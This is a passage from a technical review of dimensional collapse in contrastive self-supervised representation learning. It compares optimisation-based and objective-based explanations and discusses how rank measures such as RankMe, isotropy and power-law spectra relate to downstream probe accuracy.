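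*Drive vs. Decay* reports a larger test, on networks that learn by predicting features and use no negatives. In its linear theory, a direction escapes collapse if the force that makes it grow exceeds the force that makes it decay, and the number of such directions limits the rank that can emerge early in training. The ratio of the two forces is the product of two factors. One depends on the data and the masking that hides parts of the input, and the other on the starting weights of the predictor, the small network that makes the predictions. Halving those weights doubles every ratio, so the same data can support more or fewer directions. In experiments with more than 800 configurations on tabular data, the boundary between learning and collapse fell where the theory predicted. Since the ratio depends on both the data and the training set-up, the theory suggests that blaming only one of them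 for collapse is too simple.

The optimiser can also be varied. Muon, now popular for training language models, sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight update to one, so the update is equally large in every direction the gradient contains. This removes the cause of the lag in the two-layer example. If each singular value grows at a rate of 1 regardless of its size, values that start at 1.0 and 0.1 reach 1.4 and 0.5 by $t = 0.4$. The ratio between them falls from 10 to 2.8, whereas gradient descent raised it to 22. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the same contrast in two-layer linear networks with an ordinary prediction loss. Gradient descent learns the directions one by one, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once.

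Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared optimisers on the same architectures and data. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer to classify ImageNet photographs, and language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters to predict text. The networks trained with Muon had a higher effective rank across layers than those trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, or stochastic gradient descent, and their features transferred better. This is strong evidence that the optimiser affects how many directions a network uses.

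*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that the optimiser's effect on rank varied between settings. In a small language model, Muon preserved rank while AdamW, a variant of Adam, let it collapse. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with a matched architecture and budget, AdamW did not collapse the rank and outperformed Muon. Neither comparison used contrastive training, so it remains unclear how much of SimCLR's collapse a different optimiser would remove.

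An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues also challenges the assumption that unused directions are wasted. They trained a linear network to map four symbols to four vectors, using seven input formats and seven output formats, and showed it only some of the format pairings. Stochastic gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training pairings perfectly. With gradient descent, the hidden layer settled at a rank of about four, the true dimension of the task, and the network gave correct answers on unseen pairings. With simplified Muon, the hidden layer had a much higher effective rank, and the network memorised the training pairings, so it failed on new ones.

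## The view that collapse is what the training objective asks for

A second explanation attributes dimensional collapse to the invariance that augmentations produce. On this account, the missing directions are the ones that the chosen augmentations make useless for matching views, and even a perfect optimiser would drop them.

### Why matching views removes information

The expected InfoNCE loss is lowest when the probabilities that the network assigns to the candidate partners equal the true ones. By Bayes' rule, the true probability that a candidate $x^+$ is the partner of view $x$ is proportional to

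$$\frac{p(x^+ \mid x)}{p(x^+)}$$

The numerator is how often the augmentation produces $x^+$ from the image that $x$ came from, and the denominator is how often it produces $x^+$ across all images. A property affects this ratio only if two views of the same image share it more or less often than randomly paired views do.

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset are reddish and half bluish, and colour distortion sometimes switches the tint. Two views of different photographs have the same tint half the time. How much tint helps the network match two views of one photograph therefore depends on how often those views share it.

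| Partners share a tint | Ratio if the tints match | Ratio if they differ | How strongly a match favours a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 1.98 | 0.02 | 99 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | No preference |

In the last row, the ideal similarity between two views does not depend on tint. Every output has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so if recolouring a photograph leaves all similarities unchanged, the photograph also has a similarity of 1 with its recoloured copy, and the two outputs point in the same direction. A classifier using these outputs might separate tomatoes from bananas perfectly, but it could do no better than guess when sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones of the same shape.

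In the 60% row, tint still provides some evidence, so the loss is lowest when the network gives tint a small weight. By this argument, directions should be weakened in most practical cases and empty only when the augmentation completely destroys a property.

Chen and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2020. They conjectured that training makes the projector output invariant to augmentations, so the projector can discard information such as the colour or orientation of objects. To test this, they trained small nonlinear classifiers to guess which transformation an image had undergone, using either the backbone features or the projector output. Both had 2,048 dimensions, so a narrower output could not explain a difference in the classifiers' accuracy. For the last three rows below, they added the transformation to the usual augmentations during training.

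| What the classifier had to guess | Guessing rate | From backbone features | From projector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The projector removed almost all information about rotation and most of the information about whether an image had been noised or filtered. It kept nearly all the information that distinguishes colour from greyscale images, although the standard colour distortion includes conversion to greyscale. Networks trained in practice are evidently far from the ideal invariance in the tint example.

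Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a larger test, *Substance or Style*. They trained a large vision transformer with SimCLR on 300 million images, then trained small networks on its features to identify which of 30 transformations, if any, had been applied to an image. A linear classifier reached 88.2% accuracy on the 1,024 backbone features and 72.2% on the 128-dimensional projector output, where guessing would give about 3%. Adding a hidden layer of 16,000 units raised these figures to 93.6% and 82.8%, so some of the information that seems lost in the projector is still there but harder to extract.

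The errors also fit the invariance account. SimCLR did worst on hue, brightness and saturation, all of which its colour distortion alters, and the classifier labelled 45% of images with a strong hue shift as unaltered. Blur is the exception, since it was also used in training but could be detected from SimCLR's features about as well as from those of the other models. Keeping such information did not lower probe accuracy. A network that predicted both the transformation and the ImageNet class reached 74.5% on the class, the same as one that predicted only the class.

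### Content and style

The tint example doesn't cover the case where some properties survive augmentation better than others. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues studied this case in *Content suppresses style* (2022). They assume that a hidden set of factors generates each input through a function $g$. Content factors are identical in the two views of a positive pair, while style factors vary between them. An encoder $f$ that perfectly undoes $g$ would recover every factor. Earlier theoretical work had shown that InfoNCE leads to such an encoder when all factors vary equally between views.

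Their main result is that with even one content factor, an encoder that keeps content and drops style has a lower loss than one that recovers every factor. Two views of the same input differ only in style, so dropping style shrinks the distance between them to zero, and content alone can still separate different inputs. If every factor is style, the network keeps it, because dropping it would send all inputs to the same point and raise the loss.

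Rusak and colleagues tested the claim on artificial data with known factors by comparing the loss of the exact inverse with that of a trained encoder. When the factors lay in a box and the outputs could have any length, the exact inverse had a loss of 7.71 and the trained encoder 0.89. On a sphere, with outputs of unit length, the losses were 9.07 and 8.32. In the box case, nearly all of the reduction in loss came from pushing different inputs apart, and the positive pairs were slightly worse aligned, so the trained encoder may have lowered its loss mostly by enlarging its outputs. On the sphere, where it could not do that, the reduction came from better alignment, as the theory predicts.

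In linear networks with eight factors, style collapsed whenever at least one factor was content. A seven-layer nonlinear encoder lost style only in its last layer. Rusak and colleagues take this as a hint that the collapse may happen in the projector, leaving style intact in the backbone.

They also tried to prevent the collapse by giving content coordinates a lower temperature than style coordinates. A lower temperature makes the loss more sensitive to differences along a coordinate, so the network no longer has to shrink style to create the unequal weighting. Their theoretical section states the inequality the other way round, but the experiments that worked used the lower temperature for content. This change restored the style factors in the box, but on the sphere they also had to stop rescaling the outputs to unit length.

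The results were less clear on CIFAR-10 photographs, whose true factors are unknown, because the spectrum and accuracy changed independently. Removing the rescaling made the projector output much less collapsed but left its linear probe accuracy at 91.4%. Adding two different temperatures, each for half of the coordinates, raised accuracy to 92.5% without changing the spectrum. For the backbone features, the corresponding change from the standard method was only from 93.0% to 93.2%.

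The follow-up drops the strict division into content and style. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, let every factor vary between views, each by its own amount. Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, measures similarity as

$$-\sum_i \hat\Lambda_i \big(f_i(x^+) - f_i(x)\big)^2$$

where training also learns the positive weights $\hat\Lambda_i$. A factor that hardly changes between views should receive a large weight and a changeable one a small weight. They prove that if the data match these assumptions, the encoder with the lowest loss recovers all the factors, up to a rotation among those that vary equally. In a test with ten factors of different variability, which a generative model turned into images of digits, a linear map recovered 99.7% of the variation from AnInfoNCE features and 77.4% from InfoNCE features.

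The experiments on real images used augmentation detection as a stand-in for recovered style. The figures below are for linear probes on backbone features, and guessing would give 50% in the last column.

| Training data | Loss | Class accuracy | Average accuracy at detecting augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE, outputs not rescaled | 83.2% | 91.2% |
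| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

Changing the loss brought back much of the lost information, which is good evidence that the loss determines what survives. However, the classes became harder to read. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between real augmentations and their model of them, and their controlled tests support this explanation. When they created views of computer-generated images of seven kinds of object by altering the true factors, both losses reached 100% accuracy, and AnInfoNCE recovered far more of the factors. With ordinary combined augmentations on the same images, AnInfoNCE's accuracy fell to 84%. With a single augmentation, it beat InfoNCE on both accuracy and factor recovery, for example by 98% to 90% with colour distortion alone. Using a single augmentation doesn't solve the problem for photographs, since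 training on CIFAR-10 with colour distortion alone cut accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%.

These tests use only classes that augmentations leave intact. A task such as sorting tomatoes by ripeness would be a fairer test of recovered style, and a drop in ordinary class accuracy does not show how a network would perform on it.

### The shape of the loss in linear models

Comparing a collapsed encoder with a faithful one shows which has the lower loss, but not whether collapsed solutions are stable. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, answer this for a linear layer $W$ by treating the loss as a surface over the weights. Let $a_i$ be the variance of the data along direction $i$, $c_i$ the variance that augmentation adds there, and $w_i^2$ the squared response of the layer. Close to $W = 0$, if data and augmentation vary along the same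 set of directions, the leading part of the loss is

$$-\sum_i b_i\, w_i^2$$

When $b_i$ is positive, a small response lowers the loss, so the layer learns the direction. When $b_i$ is negative, any small response raises the loss and the direction collapses.

For InfoNCE without rescaling, the pull between views contributes $+c_i w_i^2$ and the push between different images contributes $-(a_i + c_i)w_i^2$. The augmentation terms cancel, which leaves $b_i = a_i$. The network therefore retains every direction in which the data vary, however strong the augmentation.

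Ziyin and colleagues conclude that collapse does not occur in the setting where Jing and colleagues found that strong augmentation makes a direction fade away. The results probably conflict because the two models add noise differently. In the equation from Jing and colleagues, only the second view of an image carries noise. Ziyin and colleagues add independent noise to every view, including the negatives, so noise separates different images as much as it separates two views of the same image. SimCLR augments every view, so in this respect the model from Ziyin and colleagues is closer to practice.

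The network can still respond very weakly to a direction that survives. For Gaussian data, their solution gives $w_i^2 = a_i / \big(2(a_i + c_i)^2\big)$, where $a_i$ is the data variance and $c_i$ the augmentation variance in direction $i$. With $a_i = 1$, $w_i^2$ is 0.5 without augmentation, 0.125 when the augmentation variance equals the data variance, and 0.005 when it is nine times as large. In the last case, the output variance on unaugmented images is a hundredth of its value without augmentation. The strict rank is unchanged but the effective rank has fallen, so part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse.

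The optimiser has little influence in this model because every local minimum has the highest rank that the positive $b_i$ and the layer sizes allow, and collapsed solutions with lower rank are saddle points. Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether large steps and small batches can drive training to those saddles.

Changes to the loss can reintroduce real collapse. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ removes any direction with $a_i \leq \gamma$, even if it is useful. Dropping the true partner from the denominator gives $b_i = a_i - c_i/N$ for $N$ examples, so a direction collapses if its augmentation variance is at least $N$ times its data variance. Ziyin and colleagues identify this version with SimCLR, but the SimCLR loss defined by Chen and colleagues keeps the partner in the denominator, so this mechanism does not apply to it.

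Rescaling the outputs matters more. If the average squared length of an output must be 1, direction $i$ survives only if

$$r_i > \bar r - \frac{2}{d}, \qquad r_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r_i$ over the $d$ candidate directions. The ratio $r_i$ is the share of the variance that comes from the data and not from augmentation. Suppose nine of ten directions have $r = 0.9$. The tenth collapses if its share is below about 0.68, which means that augmentation supplies more than roughly a third of its variance. Without the constraint, even nine tenths would not have removed it. SimCLR does rescale its outputs, so this case is the more relevant one, although the analysis fixes only the average length and SimCLR fixes every length.

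Ziyin and colleagues also tested whether a deep network behaves similarly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the SimCLR loss, then mapped how the loss changed as they separately rescaled the larger and smaller halves of the last layer's singular values. As they strengthened the augmentation, the loss surface changed from no collapse to partial collapse and then to complete collapse, as the linear theory predicts.

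They regard dimensional collapse as neutral in itself. In a toy regression task where only the first of two inputs determined the answer, they halved the weight of the repulsion term so that strong augmentation would cause collapse. When the augmentation targeted the irrelevant input, collapsing that input reduced the error on the task. When the augmentation noise was the same in both directions, collapse increased the error. They advise designing augmentations around what the later task does not need, which requires knowing the task. A general-purpose network has many later tasks, and one may require predicting colour while others need to ignore it.

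### Features that crowd out others

A network can also lose features that survive augmentation, which invariance does not explain. If an image contains two such features, one easy to detect and one harder but more useful, the network may learn only the easy one. This is called feature suppression. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) models it with inputs that combine a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant features, such as a background of grass or forest.

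In a linear model with $p$ outputs, features can be ranked by variance, which measures how well each one tells images apart. When there are too few outputs for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights among those that minimise the loss keeps only the features with the highest variance, and it loses the class feature if that is not one of them. Another solution with the same training loss keeps the class feature, so minimising the loss can suppress it but doesn't have to. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and in simulations it dropped the class feature once an irrelevant feature had larger variance.

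In a test on CIFAR-100, each image was given an extra channel containing a random one-bit signal, an easy feature unrelated to the class. Accuracy on the 100 classes was 11.7% for the narrowest network and 38.5% for one 32 times wider. The wider networks had more outputs, as the theory recommends, but also more capacity throughout, which would raise accuracy anyway.

If there are so many irrelevant features that nearly every image has its own, and the augmentation disturbs the class feature but leaves the irrelevant ones intact, the small-weight solution ignores the class feature however many outputs the network has. An example is a digit on a coloured background, with augmentations that do not alter colour. Here stronger augmentation recovers the lost feature, the reverse of its effect in the tint example, because it stops the network from relying on the background.

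Class collapse is a related failure in supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels and treats any two images of the same class as a positive pair. The loss is lowest when every training image of a class has the same output. This seems the clearest case of an objective that requires collapse, though Xue and colleagues prove that it does so only for the training images. Of the networks that reach the lowest possible training loss, some still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly, but the one with the smallest weights does not.

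Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels and tested it on the 100 narrower classes. Accuracy on the narrow classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes never fell. Adding the ordinary unsupervised contrastive loss, which requires the network to tell individual images apart, raised final accuracy on the narrow classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. Xue and colleagues conjecture that the network unlearns the narrow classes because gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. If so, many networks satisfy the objective, and the optimiser leads to a collapsed one.

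### The projector as a filter

If the loss favours discarding information, it is surprising that backbone features remain useful. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that a good projector discards information on the backbone's behalf. They write $Z_1$ for the backbone features, $Z_2$ for the projector output, $R$ for the training target (which views belong together) and $Y$ for the labels of a later task. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If each stage of the network depends only on the stage before it, then

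$$I(Y;Z_1) \;\geq\; I(Z_1;R) - I(Z_1;Z_2) + I(R;Y)$$

The guarantee improves when the backbone features contain more information about the training target and when the projector passes on less other information. A second inequality implies that the backbone features can contain more information about $Y$ than the projector output by at most the amount of information the projector discards.

The first inequality is too weak to support the argument. $I(Z_1;R)$ cannot exceed $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, because the backbone's output shares information with the target only through the projector. The guarantee is therefore at most $I(R;Y)$, the information that the training target itself holds about the task. For the tomatoes, if training randomised tint completely, $I(R;Y)$ is close to zero, and the inequality would hold even if the backbone's output contained no information about colour. The second inequality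 allows the output to contain more information but does not guarantee it.

The experiments support the account more than the inequalities do. Across SimCLR networks with different projectors, estimates of the two bounds had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with backbone accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues then tested stronger filtering in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where standard SimCLR reached 58.1% accuracy. Penalizing the information shared by backbone and projector raised accuracy to 59.4%. Rounding each projector output to one of 30 levels gave 60.2%, and a projector that kept only the largest 0.1% of its hidden activations gave 62.0%. Gains on a 100-class subset of ImageNet were about one percentage point. In each case accuracy rose and then fell as the filter grew stronger. All these figures are for classes in the training dataset, so they show that filtering can help on tasks the augmentations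 suit, but they do not test transfer.

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, explain more directly how a backbone could keep what its projector weakens. They analyse two linear layers, with the second as the projector, trained with a close relative of InfoNCE. A feature has strength $\phi$, the augmentation randomises it with probability $\alpha$, and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects every feature. If the projector output has room for the feature, its weight there is

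$$\gamma^2 = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi}{\phi^2 + \sigma^2}$$

and its weight in the backbone is $\gamma$. The two layers have the same singular values, by the alignment that the optimisation account also uses, so each layer supplies the square root of the total. With $\phi = 1$ and negligible noise, the weights are as follows.

| Chance that augmentation randomises the feature | Weight in the projector output | Weight in the backbone |
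|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The backbone behaves like a milder version of the output. The formula also gives low weight to very strong features. With $\sigma = 1$, the output weight is 0.5 at $\phi = 1$ but only about 0.1 at either $\phi = 0.1$ or $\phi = 10$. A feature that is too strong can therefore be underweighted even when the augmentation never changes it.

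If augmentation completely destroys a feature, the feature disappears from both layers when they are linear, but the backbone can keep it when they are nonlinear. Xue and colleagues analyse units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For suitable starting weights, the destroyed feature ends with zero weight in the output but a nonzero weight in the backbone. Once the signal falls below the projector's threshold, it no longer affects the loss, so no gradient removes it from the backbone. Weight decay would eventually remove it, but they estimate that the tiny values in common use have little effect over a normal training run.

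To test the theory, they pasted handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs, trained with augmentations that sometimes deleted the digit from one view, and tested the network on digits alone. The backbone's advantage over the projector output grew as they deleted digits more often, and strong weight decay eliminated it. They also replaced the projector with a fixed rule that multiplies each successive coordinate by a smaller constant. In the digit task, this rule matched a trained projector at 97.3% accuracy, against 77.0% with neither the rule nor a projector, so unequal weighting can explain the whole benefit there. When they trained with supervised contrastive learning on CIFAR-100's broad labels and tested on the narrow ones, accuracy was 21.8% with neither, 30.2% with the fixed rule and 36.0% with a trained projector, so the rule accounts for a little over half of the projector's gain.

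### Where the two views predict different things

Weak augmentation seems the natural way to test the invariance argument against the optimisation account. If two views of an image are nearly identical, every property helps to match them, so the invariance argument predicts no collapse. The optimisation account predicts that some directions will still lag, as they do in the multilayer toy networks of Jing and colleagues.

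The test is less decisive for losses that rescale the outputs, because collapse under weak augmentation would not prove that the optimiser was responsible. Ziyin and colleagues find that with these losses, weak augmentation itself causes severe collapse if the linear layer also has a constant offset. Each direction the layer learns takes up about half a unit of output variance, so if the average squared length is 1, the layer can learn only two directions. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as lengthening the outputs, so the limit would be about 20 at $\tau = 0.1$, although the approximation is less reliable there.

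Which directions are missing is more informative. If the objective causes collapse, they should encode whatever the augmentation alters, whereas if optimisation causes it, they should depend on the starting weights and on how weakly the data vary along them. SimCLR's trouble with hue, brightness and saturation fits the first prediction. So does the recovery of augmentation information with AnInfoNCE, which would not be expected if optimisation were the only cause. But the Muon results show that the optimiser matters too, at least outside contrastive training.

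Longer training should also help distinguish the accounts. On the stepwise account, a direction that is learned late may only need more time. If the objective penalizes a direction, more training should not bring it back and may remove it, as happened to the narrow classes in the CIFAR-100 run after epoch 200. That run used labels, which push the network to merge images much more strongly than augmentation does. A comparable test for SimCLR would be to train for a long time with fixed augmentations and check whether the accuracy of a linear probe for hue keeps rising or starts to fall.

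## Why unused dimensions might or might not matter to a later task

Dimensional collapse harms a later task only if the missing directions would have helped with it. Researchers rarely know the later task when they train the network, so every theoretical argument for or against high rank rests on assumptions about that task.

### What a linear probe cannot recover

The simplest argument for high rank concerns linear probes. Let $Z$ be the feature matrix, with one row per image, and $Y$ the table of targets, with one column per class and a 1 in the column of each image's class. The probe predicts $P = ZW + \mathbf{1}b^\top$, where $W$ holds its weights and $b$ adds a constant to each column. Multiplying $Z$ by $W$ cannot raise its rank, and the constants add at most one, so features of rank $R$ give predictions of rank at most $R+1$. Garrido and colleagues combine this fact with the Eckart–Young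 theorem of 1936, which gives the smallest error a low-rank matrix can achieve when it approximates another matrix. For $C$ classes, the squared error of the probe then satisfies

$$\|Y-P\|_F^2 \;\geq\; \sum_{r=R+2}^{C}\sigma_r^2(Y)$$

where $\sigma_r(Y)$ is the $r$-th largest singular value of $Y$. Garrido and colleagues start the sum at $R+1$, which overlooks the rank that the constants add.

With ten equally common classes, all ten singular values of the label matrix $Y$ are equal. The probe's constant terms account for one by predicting the average, and the other nine account for the variance around it. Features of rank 5 can cover at most five of those nine, so the probe leaves at least 4/9 of the target variance unexplained, even on its own training images. Features of rank 9 could remove the error entirely. iNaturalist has 8,142 classes. If they were equally common, 2,048 features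 could explain at most about a quarter of the variance, even without collapse.

However, the bound concerns squared error, and a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. Suppose the features have two dimensions and the centres of the ten classes lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. By the bound, at least 7/9 of the variance is unexplained. But if the weights for each class equal its centre, an image at a centre scores 1 for its own class and at most 0.81 for any other, so the classifier classifies all ten centres correctly. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a similar bound holds for classification if one trains a separate classifier for each class against the rest. Those classifiers also work here, because the centres are the corners of a regular decagon and a straight line can separate any corner from the other nine.

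The main problem with using only two dimensions is that the class centres are crowded together. With ten classes, neighbouring centres on the circle are 0.62 apart, whereas in nine dimensions ten centres of the same length can all be 1.49 apart. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 affects every feature, the two-dimensional classifier makes errors on about 12% of images and the nine-dimensional one on fewer than 0.1%. With 1,000 classes on the circle, neighbours would be only 0.006 apart, and the same noise would make the classifier misclassify almost every image.

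Garrido and colleagues propose that the best possible training accuracy in classification rises with rank but levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Jing and colleagues found about 30 empty directions in a SimCLR projector output, but nearly 100 others remained, which is plenty for ten classes. By this argument, a single task needs a high rank only if it has many classes.

### Random labels and real ones

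Garrido and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Take $N$ points in $R$ dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and label each one by tossing a coin. The chance that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups is

$$2^{\,1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{R-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For 20 points, the chance rises steeply around ten dimensions.

| Dimensions | Chance of separating 20 randomly labelled points |
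|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 99% |
| 20 | 100% |

Real labels follow visible properties of the images, and one good direction can be enough to separate two classes, so this argument for high rank is weaker than it would be if later tasks were random labellings. The formula averages over all of the roughly one million ways to label 20 points, and almost none of them correspond to anything a person would want to predict. A probe that can separate random labels can also memorise its training labels, so this ability doesn't show that it will classify new images correctly.

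The theorem is even less informative for a probe trained on a large dataset. The chance that a random two-class labelling is linearly separable is 50% when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it falls quickly as points are added. With a million labelled images, it is practically zero whether the features have rank 200 or 2,000. To get from training accuracy to test accuracy, Garrido and colleagues assume that linear probes do not overfit. This is most plausible when labelled images far outnumber features, but Cover's formula then gives practically the same chance for different ranks.

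Both theorems also concern strict rank. Garrido and colleagues extend them to RankMe as a smooth version of strict rank, but the two measures can disagree. Features with singular values 10, 10, 10 and 0 have a RankMe of 3, and features with 10, 10, 1 and 1 have a RankMe of 2.71. The second set has the lower RankMe but the higher strict rank, so it puts a looser limit on what a probe can fit. A probe with unrestricted weights can multiply the two weak directions by ten. Low variance hurts the probe only when its weights are limited or labels are scarce.

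### Isotropy as protection against an unknown task

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) consider the case of limited weights. Their method trains without negatives and pushes features towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. To support this target, they compare two sets of features that span the same directions and have the same total variance, spread evenly across those directions in one set and unevenly in the other.

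Their first result is about ridge regression, a linear probe trained with a penalty of strength $w$ on large weights. The penalty shrinks the probe's weight along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by the fraction $w/(\lambda + w)$. The table shows an example with two directions, a total variance of 2 and $w = 0.1$.

| Variances | Weight lost along the first direction | Weight lost along the second direction | Sum of $1/\lambda$ |
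|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9% | 9% | 2 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 5% | 50% | 10.5 |

If the later task depends on the second direction, the uneven features perform much worse. Balestriero and LeCun prove that such a task always exists when the eigenvalues differ. The uneven features would still perform better on a task that depends on the first direction. Isotropic features are therefore the safest choice when the task is unknown, but other features can be better for a known task.

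A second result concerns how much the weights vary from one training set to another when there is no penalty. This variation is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda$, so it is about five times as large for the uneven features. But the predictions are no worse, because two sets of features that span the same directions give exactly the same fit under ordinary least squares. The weights vary most along the directions where the features vary least, so the two effects cancel.

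The third result gives the Gaussian shape. It concerns a nearest-neighbour classifier that averages the labels of all training points within a radius $r_0$. If the points are denser on one side of an image, most of the neighbours come from that side and pull the average towards their labels. To leading order, the part of the squared bias that depends on the feature distribution $p$ is proportional to the Fisher information

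$$J(p) = \int \|\nabla \log p(z)\|^2\, p(z)\, dz$$

which measures how steeply the density changes. For a given covariance, a Gaussian has the lowest $J$, equal to the sum of $1/\lambda$, and for a given total variance this sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Balestriero and LeCun obtain a similar result for kernel regression, in which nearer points count more.

These proofs rely on a precise version of "the task is unknown". In the nearest-neighbour case, the target's slope must be equally likely to point in any direction and have the same average steepness everywhere. It must also be uncorrelated with the target's curvature, since a correlation would add a term of the same size that also depends on $p$. Class labels often violate the steepness condition. If the features form one cluster per class, the label is constant within each cluster and changes only in the nearly empty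 gaps between them. Tight clusters make nearest-neighbour classification easy, even though the Fisher information penalizes them.

The assumption that both sets span the same directions also leaves out cases where collapse helps, such as the toy regression of Ziyin and colleagues, in which the lost input was irrelevant. Manna and colleagues argue that forcing isotropy on a whole network through its weights over-regularizes it. They point out that anisotropic features help separate an object's shape from its appearance in 3D scene reconstruction, and that a regularizer that made language models less isotropic improved their performance on tasks about meaning. These examples show that isotropy is not always best, but because they come from other fields, they are weak evidence about contrastive image networks.

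Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, accept the argument as a worst-case result but argue that natural tasks have structure that anisotropic features can exploit. They also found that LeJEPA does not reach its own target, since the effective dimension of its features stayed far below their width throughout training. One cause is the regulariser, which projects a batch of features onto random lines and compares each projection with a bell curve. When Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 vectors of width 64 to a subspace and optimised them to pass this test, every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Increasing the number of lines did not help, but a larger batch did.

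The other cause is a conflict within the loss. The term that pulls views together is lower when images whose views disagree have shorter feature vectors. Length then depends on direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari got better probe accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when they left out a term that enforced this independence. Good results from LeJEPA are therefore not evidence that isotropic Gaussian features are best. But Das and Chaudhari's proposed regulariser still spreads the directions evenly over a sphere, so they object to the Gaussian shape, not to using many dimensions.

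### Spectra that decay as a power law

A flat spectrum is one end of a range. In many networks, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, which is a power law with exponent $\alpha$. He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, use the exponent as a scale from whitened (isotropic) features, which have an exponent of 0, to collapsed ones. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, proposed the exponent as a label-free measure of quality, and argued that features are best when it is close to 1. For 2,048 features, exact power laws would give these values:

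| Exponent | Variance in the top direction | Variance in the top 100 directions | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 5% | 2,048 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 21% | about 1,960 |
| 1 | 12% | 63% | about 1,590 |
| 2 | 61% | 99% | about 280 |

A spectrum with an exponent of 1 is far from collapse, but a search for the highest RankMe would not select it. Both measures penalize a steep spectrum, but only RankMe favors a flat one.

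Arputharaj and colleagues trace the theoretical support for an exponent of 1 to a 2020 result by Bartlett and colleagues. It concerns linear regression with many more features than labelled examples, so that the regression can fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. If the spectrum is steep, the regression has to fit the label errors using a few strong directions, which makes its predictions on new inputs worse. If the spectrum is too flat, the signal is lost among a huge number of equally strong directions. In between, the regression can fit the signal with a few strong directions and the errors with a long tail of weak ones, with little harm to predictions. In the limit of infinitely many features, the only power law with this property has an exponent of 1, with an additional logarithmic factor to keep the total variance finite.

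The result applies to a later task only if the strong directions contain the information the task needs, an assumption that Balestriero and LeCun do not make. It also applies only when labels are scarce. A probe with 2,048 features and a million labelled images cannot fit every label, so an exponent of 1 is not special in that case. This agrees with He and Ozay's finding that the degree of whitening affects generalisation most when labels are few.

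The exponent is also hard to measure. Agrawal and colleagues fit a straight line to the spectrum on logarithmic axes, but Arputharaj and colleagues warn that the slope depends on which eigenvalues one includes. They used those from the tenth up to 90% of the width. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law does not fit projector outputs, and a spectrum that drops abruptly has no single slope to measure. These problems don't show whether the exponent or RankMe better predicts accuracy on real tasks, which has to be tested empirically.

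### The directions that a task uses

Total variance and effective rank both include directions that a task does not use. Arputharaj and colleagues point out that effective rank counts every high-variance direction, whether or not it carries information about the classes. They therefore expected effective rank to detect collapse reliably but to measure quality poorly.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, make this precise for a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. To tell class $i$ from class $j$, only variation along the line between their centres matters. With $u_{ij}$ as the unit vector along that line, $d_{ij}$ as the distance between the centres and $\Sigma_i$ as the covariance within class $i$, they define

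$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^\top \Sigma_i\, u_{ij}}{d_{ij}^2}$$

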